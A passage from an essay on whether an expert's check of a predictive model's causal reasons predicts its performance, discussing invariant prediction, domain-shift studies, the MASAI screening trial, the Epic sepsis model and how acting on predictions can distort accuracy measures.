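| An effect of past treatment or policy | Compare people who received the same treatment, or the periods before and after a policy changed | The pattern disappears or shrinks |
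| A shortcut | Change only the suspected feature and rerun the model, then test it where the feature no longer goes with the outcome | The prediction changes, and accuracy drops in the new setting |
| A possible discovery | Have outsiders measure the feature, test it on untouched data and run an experiment if possible | The pattern survives |

The first test requires only a patient check of the records, while the last may take years. Running the tests in this order also makes it harder for researchers to report a typing error as a discovery.

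Suppose a model predicts a higher risk of infection after surgery for patients with a recorded penicillin allergy. A surgeon knows of no reason why the allergy would cause an infection. She first checks the records and finds that many of these patients aren't really allergic to penicillin. That is a serious problem with the data, but it doesn't explain why patients with a recorded allergy get more infections.

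Next she asks whether hospitals treated these patients differently. They did, because surgeons usually avoid the standard antibiotic if a patient reports the allergy. In a study of more than 8,000 patients, those with a reported allergy had about 50% higher odds of infection, and the use of second-choice antibiotics accounted for the entire difference (Blumenthal, Ryan and colleagues, 2018). The surgeon can stop looking for causes there. The model is right about the records, and the useful response is to test patients for the allergy before surgery so that more of them can have the better drug.

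If the difference had remained among patients who received the same antibiotic, she would have looked for a shortcut. For example, one hospital might record allergies more carefully and also take on the most difficult operations. The allergy entry should then stop predicting infection when she compares patients within a single hospital. Asking whether something about allergic people makes wounds heal badly would be worthwhile only if the entry still predicted infection.

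The steps don't separate the explanations perfectly. Pacemaker wires on a chest X-ray are both a result of past treatment and a shortcut. Comparing people who had the same treatment can also mislead, unless researchers assigned it at random. A pattern that passes every test might still be a shortcut nobody has thought of.

A hospital often has to decide whether to use the model before anyone has finished these tests. It should then consider what would happen if it acted on the pattern and the pattern was misleading. If a hospital had acted on the pattern in the pneumonia records, some asthma patients might have died at home. If a knee X-ray suggests hidden damage, the hospital could start by offering the patient another examination.

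## Whether agreement predicts performance, and what outcome testing adds

A hospital could check a model's reasons perfectly and still find that the model works badly on its patients. The argument's fifth premise is that this is less likely if the reasons match the known causes. Researchers have tested versions of the premise, with mixed results. Others think hospitals don't need the premise, because they can measure how well a model works and ignore its reasons.

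### Why causes should hold up in new places

Suppose two hospitals each see 300 patients with a cough, 100 of whom smoke. At both hospitals, 20% of the smokers and 5% of the non-smokers have a certain lung disease, which makes 30 cases at each. Doctors at the first hospital give inhalers to 90% of the patients with the disease and 10% of the others, so 27 of the 54 patients with inhalers have the disease. Doctors at the second give inhalers to half of the patients with the disease and half of the others, so 15 of the 150 patients with inhalers have it.

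A model trained on inhalers at the first hospital would give every inhaler user at the second a 50% risk, five times the true risk, while a model trained on smoking would predict the risk correctly at both.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) give the general principle in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. If a model uses all the direct causes of an outcome, the relation between those causes and the outcome stays the same when other things change. In symbols,

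Yᵉ = g(X_Sᵉ, εᵉ)

where e is the environment, such as a hospital, X_S is the set of direct causes and ε is random noise that is independent of them. The patients can differ in any way from one hospital to another, but the function g and the distribution of the noise must be the same everywhere.

This works only if the set of direct causes is complete and nothing affects the outcome by another route, as a new treatment for the lung disease would. Indirect causes may not be good enough. For example, salt affects the risk of stroke through blood pressure. If one hospital controls everyone's blood pressure with drugs, salt will predict strokes less well there, but blood pressure will predict them as before. Peters and colleagues also mostly assume that no hidden factor influences the outcome.

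They use the principle to find causes. A program tries different sets of features and keeps those whose relation to the outcome looks the same in every environment. It then reports only the features that all of these sets share. It would report nothing for the two hospitals above, because the disease is equally common at both and so a set with no features also passes. If the second hospital had more smokers, it would have more disease, the empty set would fail, and the program could identify smoking as a cause.

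### Sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether models trained on causes perform better in new settings. They used 16 datasets, with outcomes such as diabetes, death in hospital, income and voting. Each dataset had a natural division between the people used for training and those used for testing. For diabetes, the two groups differed by race.

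The researchers sorted the features using published research and the help of a medical practitioner. They classed education and past smoking as causes of diabetes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They classed obesity as only "arguably causal", because it can lead to diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.

The main comparison used about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, the models given every available feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, on both familiar and new groups. Models given the longer list of arguable causes did better than those given only the clear causes.

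One might still expect the causal models to start from a lower accuracy and lose less of it. Nastl and Hardt measured this with the shift gap:

shift gap = accuracy in the new group − accuracy in the familiar group

A model that drops from 85% to 80% has a gap of −5 points. In seven tasks, the models with all the features lost significantly less than those with only clear causes. The causal models did better only at predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

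In the five tasks where the researchers had identified effects of the outcome, adding them to the causes also improved accuracy in the new group every time. On their own, these effects sometimes predicted extremely badly in the new group. The researchers also tried 500 random selections of features for each task. A few significantly beat the full set, all in the task of predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Models did better in that task without the skill that the question tested, even though that skill is obviously a cause of the answer. Nastl and Hardt couldn't explain this.

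These results are strong evidence against using only known causes, but the restriction was severe. The causal models used five of 7,491 features to predict deaths in hospital, and in seven tasks they did little more than give the most common answer. An expert who checks a model's reasons wouldn't normally impose this restriction, since she can also accept effects that help prediction, such as fever.

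### How both results can be true

A small invented example shows when a causal model should win. Suppose the severity of an infection, Y, depends on how much of the germ a patient took in, X, and on random variation, N. A blood test, Z, measures the severity with an error, M:

Y = X + N

Z = Y + M

X, N and M are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that uses only the cause predicts X and is wrong by N, so its average squared error is 1. The best model with both features predicts ½X + ½Z and is wrong by ½N − ½M, so its average squared error is ½.

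If a new hospital's blood test reads d units too high, the second model's average squared error there becomes ½ + d²/4, while the first model's stays at 1.

| Units by which the test reads too high | Error with the cause only | Error with the cause and the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.75 |

The causal model predicts better only if the test is off by more than about 1.4 units, or 1.4 times the typical size of its random error. The mathematical results in favour of causal models concern the worst case, in which the other features can change by any amount. Nastl and Hardt accept those results but doubt that such big changes are common in tabular data like theirs. In their simulations, too, causal features predicted better only when the shift was strong.

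They suggest another reason that using all the available variables tends to work. Two hospitals may differ only in how many patients of each kind they have. If a 70-year-old smoker on dialysis has a 30% risk at both, a model that predicts her risk correctly at one will also do so at the other, even if the second hospital has three times as many patients like her. This holds whether the model relied on causes, effects or proxies.

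Some shifts are large, though. The networks that detected COVID-19 from the letters on X-rays lost half their predictive performance in new hospitals. Nastl and Hardt themselves say causal methods may help predict pneumonia deaths outside hospital, where the asthma rule would mislead.

The fifth premise therefore needs a narrower reading. Agreement with known causes protects a model against large changes in the features that aren't causes, but may make it less accurate if those features stay much the same. An expert should ask whether other hospitals calibrate their blood tests in the same way, rather than object to the test on the grounds that it measures an effect.

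A cause can also have a weaker effect in one place than in another. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. An education expert who had read only the Tennessee research would have approved a model that was wrong for California.

A hospital can combine what the expert knows with a few records of its own. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study this in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* In their example, a model has to predict skin cancer in a population whose skin tone differs from that of the training population. One symptom will look different there, so the model should leave it out. Another may also look different, so there are two candidate models, one with that symptom and one without.

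The new hospital can use its own patients to choose between them. For linear models, the number of patients it needs grows roughly in proportion to

log(K) / Δ

where K is the number of candidate models and Δ is how much worse the next-best candidate's error is at the new hospital. If Δ halves, the hospital needs about twice as many patients. With too few, no method can reliably exploit the difference between the models. Kostin and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge, even if incomplete, helps most after a large shift, because large shifts make the candidates easier to tell apart.

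Developers can also try to balance predictive performance against causal agreement during training. *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) describes a method for medical predictions that penalises a model according to the gap between each feature's estimated statistical contribution and its estimated causal one. The model can still use an informative biomarker that isn't a cause, but doing so increases the penalty.

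None of these studies tests the argument's premise exactly. They compare models that researchers built from different features or by different methods. To test the expert's check, researchers would have to ask experts to grade finished models that are equally accurate in the setting where they were developed, then see whether the models with higher grades perform better in other settings.

### One disease model, two questions

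Causal knowledge can also improve a model's answers without retraining. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) showed this in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, using a network of hundreds of risk factors, diseases and symptoms, with arrows from causes to effects. Doctors and epidemiologists had set the network's probabilities.

One of their examples is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Many elderly smokers have emphysema, so a program that ranks diseases by probability may put emphysema near the top. But emphysema is unlikely to be causing these symptoms, and angina is a better explanation.

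Their alternative ranks each disease by the number of symptoms that would be expected to disappear if a doctor could cure that disease alone. This equals

P(disease | evidence) × (average number of symptoms removed, if the patient has the disease)

Suppose the patient has a 40% chance of emphysema and a 30% chance of angina. If curing emphysema would remove 0.1 of her symptoms on average and curing angina would remove two, the scores are 0.04 for emphysema and 0.6 for angina. The program now ranks angina first, although the disease model hasn't changed. To calculate the effect of a cure, the program needs the direction of the causal arrows in the model.

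Richens and colleagues tested both rankings on 1,671 written cases and compared them with 44 doctors, each of whom diagnosed at least 50. The doctors could list as many diseases as they liked for each case, and the program had to give a list of the same length. On average, the doctors' lists included the true disease 71.4% of the time. The program's lists included it 72.5% of the time with the ordinary ranking and 77.3% with the causal one.

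The causal ranking moved the true disease up in 24.7% of cases and down in 1.9%. The program's first choice was right only about 2.5% more often, so most of the improvement was further down the list. The gains were larger for rare diseases.

The study came from Babylon Health, a company that developed diagnostic software. The writer of each case began with a disease and described an invented patient who had it. This gave the researchers a known right answer, which hospital records often lack, but it may have favoured a program that works out which disease would produce the symptoms. A real patient may have two diseases and a symptom that neither caused.

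The experiment provides little evidence about performance in new hospitals, because conditions were the same in training and testing. But it shows that causal knowledge can raise accuracy by several points when the question is itself causal, as a diagnosis often is.

### The case for judging models by their results

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that accuracy should come before explanation. He describes an older ideal in which a computer system justifies its advice using a model of cause and effect in its field. Like Howick, he points out that doctors often can't justify their own treatments this way. Psychiatrists, for example, have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed account of how it works.

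Treatments based on convincing causal theories have also killed people, as the trial of drugs for extra heartbeats showed. London concludes that insisting on explanations at the expense of accuracy can harm patients in a field where much causal knowledge is uncertain or missing.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar view from the weaknesses of explanations. They argue that current methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual decision. A heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced a network's output, so a doctor will tend to assume that the network used the features she would have looked for there. They recommend thorough validation instead. They would still keep explanations, and *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute article about a talk by Ghassemi,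 says that people should use them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave this position a philosophical basis in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it. Most people can't explain how a thermometer works, but they have good reason to trust it because thermometers are nearly always right. A doctor could trust a model in the same way. Durán and Jongsma add that a reliable result doesn't by itself settle what she should do with it.

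Their evidence of reliability includes tests of the software, its record in earlier use and the knowledge of experts. So even on their view, an expert's opinion of a model can be some evidence that it is reliable.

A thermometer that is reliable in a sickroom may be useless in an oven. Someone who knows how it works can predict this, but its record in sickrooms isn't enough to go on. A hospital has the same problem whenever it relies on another hospital's tests of a model. It has to decide whether its own patients, equipment and procedures are similar enough, and it can decide better if it knows what the model relies on. I think this is the best reply to the view that a model's reasons don't matter.

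Giovanni Cinà and colleagues answered the critics in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022). They accept that current methods have faults, but argue that explanations are the main tool for keeping control of AI systems and that clinical validation alone isn't enough. A trial measures average results over many patients, so a doctor can't learn from it that the patient in front of her had a seizure half an hour ago.

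Critics who share London's view have called the preference for explainable models a "lethal prejudice" because it can mean choosing a less accurate model. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that the benefit depends on what doctors and patients do with the output. Suppose a readable model detects 80 of 100 cancers and an unreadable one detects 90. If doctors act on 90% of the readable model's warnings and only 70% of the other's, they act on 72 cancers with the readable model and 63 with the unreadable one.

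These figures are invented, and the reply works only if explanations make doctors much more willing to follow good advice. In the ultrasound study, explanations had no significant effect on how far clinicians relied on the model. A trial could settle part of the dispute.

### What a large trial can show

The MASAI trial tested AI in breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

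Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual double reading. They then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

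| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the screening found, and specificity is the share of healthy women it correctly cleared. The trial mainly aimed to show that using AI didn't raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its aim narrowly, since the top of that interval was just under the limit of 1.20.

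The news site ecancer reported that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The trial didn't establish this, because its confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. The percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, yet interval cancers fell by only about 11, from 93 to 82. Some of the roughly 80 extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the two years, and some might never have harmed the woman. Deaths from breast cancer would be better evidence, but counting them takes many more years.

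Even so, the trial is far better evidence than an expert could get from reading heatmaps. It compared women's outcomes, with radiologists using the system in their ordinary work. This didn't require knowing what the system looked for in a mammogram, so the trial would have revealed a harmful shortcut that nobody had thought of, provided the shortcut did enough damage to show up in the totals.

The trial also took almost five years from the first patient to the final results, and developers can release several versions of a system in that time. A clinic with a newer version, different scanners or less experienced radiologists has to judge whether the results still apply. England is starting a larger trial, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The English trial should help show how well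 the benefits carry over to another country.

### A sepsis model at an outside hospital

Many models come into use without such a trial. Hundreds of American hospitals had a sepsis model from Epic, which sells medical records software, before independent researchers published a large test of it. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in 2021.

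Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. About one in eight of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Outcome testing revealed the problem, but only when it was done on local patients. Epic's own figures also came from outcome tests, and a hospital that judged the model by them would have expected much better performance.

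An expert might have suspected the problem from the model's inputs. The news organisation STAT later reported that one input was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected those suspicions, as with the X-ray model that relied on pacemaker wires. An intensive care doctor could have objected to this input within minutes, but she couldn't have predicted an AUC of 0.63.

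van Amsterdam and colleagues raise another possibility about results like these. If doctors act on a warning and prevent the illness, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. A model can therefore seem less accurate because it is helping. This could explain part of the drop in Michigan only if doctors there were acting on the scores.

### When accuracy rises and more patients die

The opposite can also happen. In van Amsterdam's hypothetical example, a cancer centre stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours because a model predicts that they will die soon. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy doesn't help the patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 of whom survive six months either way. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive that long with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

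The model gives only two different predictions, one for each kind of tumour, so its AUC is

½ × [P(slow | survived) + P(fast | died)]

While everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the 100 survivors have slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 100 patients who die have fast-growing ones. The AUC is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.60. After the centre starts using the model, 60 of the 80 survivors have slow-growing tumours and 80 of the 120 patients who die have fast-growing ones. The AUC rises to ½ × (0.75 + 0.67), or 0.71.

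So 20 more patients have died, and the model looks better than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found similar increases in simulations that didn't assume extreme treatment effects.

An expert who checked this model's reasons might also have approved it, because the model relies on tumour growth, and fast-growing tumours kill people sooner. To find the problem, she would have to ask which patients radiotherapy helps, which is a different causal question from what makes patients die. Agreement with known causes is useful here only if those causes are the ones that matter for the decision.

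A good model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. A model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.66. If doctors then treat the high-risk patients and only 10 of them have a heart attack, the AUC falls to 0.50, which is no better than chance. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would withdraw the model, even though using it prevented 20 heart attacks.

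Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed in both examples. The cancer model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% now do. The heart model predicts heart attacks in 30% of high-risk patients, but 10% have one. Poor calibration doesn't show whether the change was good or bad, so someone also has to look at what happened to the patients and how their treatment changed.

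Comparing deaths before and after doctors start using a model can mislead, because other things change at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to some doctors or clinics at random and compares their patients with those of the other doctors or clinics. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a previous policy of treating everybody or nobody, so they don't show how common such harm is in practice.

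### Where trials are scarce

Courts can't easily measure whether a risk model is right, because when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have committed a crime if released. Lenders have a milder version of this problem because they see repayments only from the applicants they accept.

A court can test a model's risk score by randomising whether the judge sees it. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges used a risk score to decide whom to release before trial. Seeing the score made little overall difference to the judges' decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. This kind of experiment can show whether a score is useful, but not whether using a defendant's age or sex is fair.

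Economists can run trials of some policies, such as job training, but a central bank can't test interest rates this way because it sets them for a whole economy at once. It can sometimes use the idea behind invariant prediction instead. Peters and colleagues recommend their method when randomised studies aren't feasible, and it doesn't require researchers to know exactly what changed between environments.

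The earlier example of inflation and unemployment shows how this could work. Unemployment followed the rule u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. Suppose an economist has data from one period when people expected 2% inflation and another when they expected 4%. The data fit u = 6 − 0.5π in the first period and u = 7 − 0.5π in the second. The relation between inflation and unemployment has shifted, so a model with inflation alone fails. If she adds expected inflation, one equation fits both periods.

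She can do this only if expectations have changed at some point in her data. If they had always been 2%, both models would have passed, and she would have needed economic theory to see that the first one was fragile. Even with varied data, the method may find nothing. Nastl and Hardt tried it on six of their tasks, and it identified possible causes in only one.

A causal check is therefore worth more where there is no trial. Invented numbers can illustrate this. In the earlier example of 200 models, passing an expert's check raised the probability that a model was sound from 50% to 75%, a gain of 25 percentage points. If sound models are also ten times as likely as flawed ones to do well in a good trial, success in the trial alone raises the probability from 50% to 91%. Passing the check as well raises it to 97%, a gain of only 6 points, assuming that the two tests make unrelated mistakes.

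But trials are also one of the main ways a field learns about causes, so experts in fields with few trials tend to have less settled knowledge to use. If economists disagree so much that sound models are only 1.5 times as likely as flawed ones to pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is sound from 50% to 60%.
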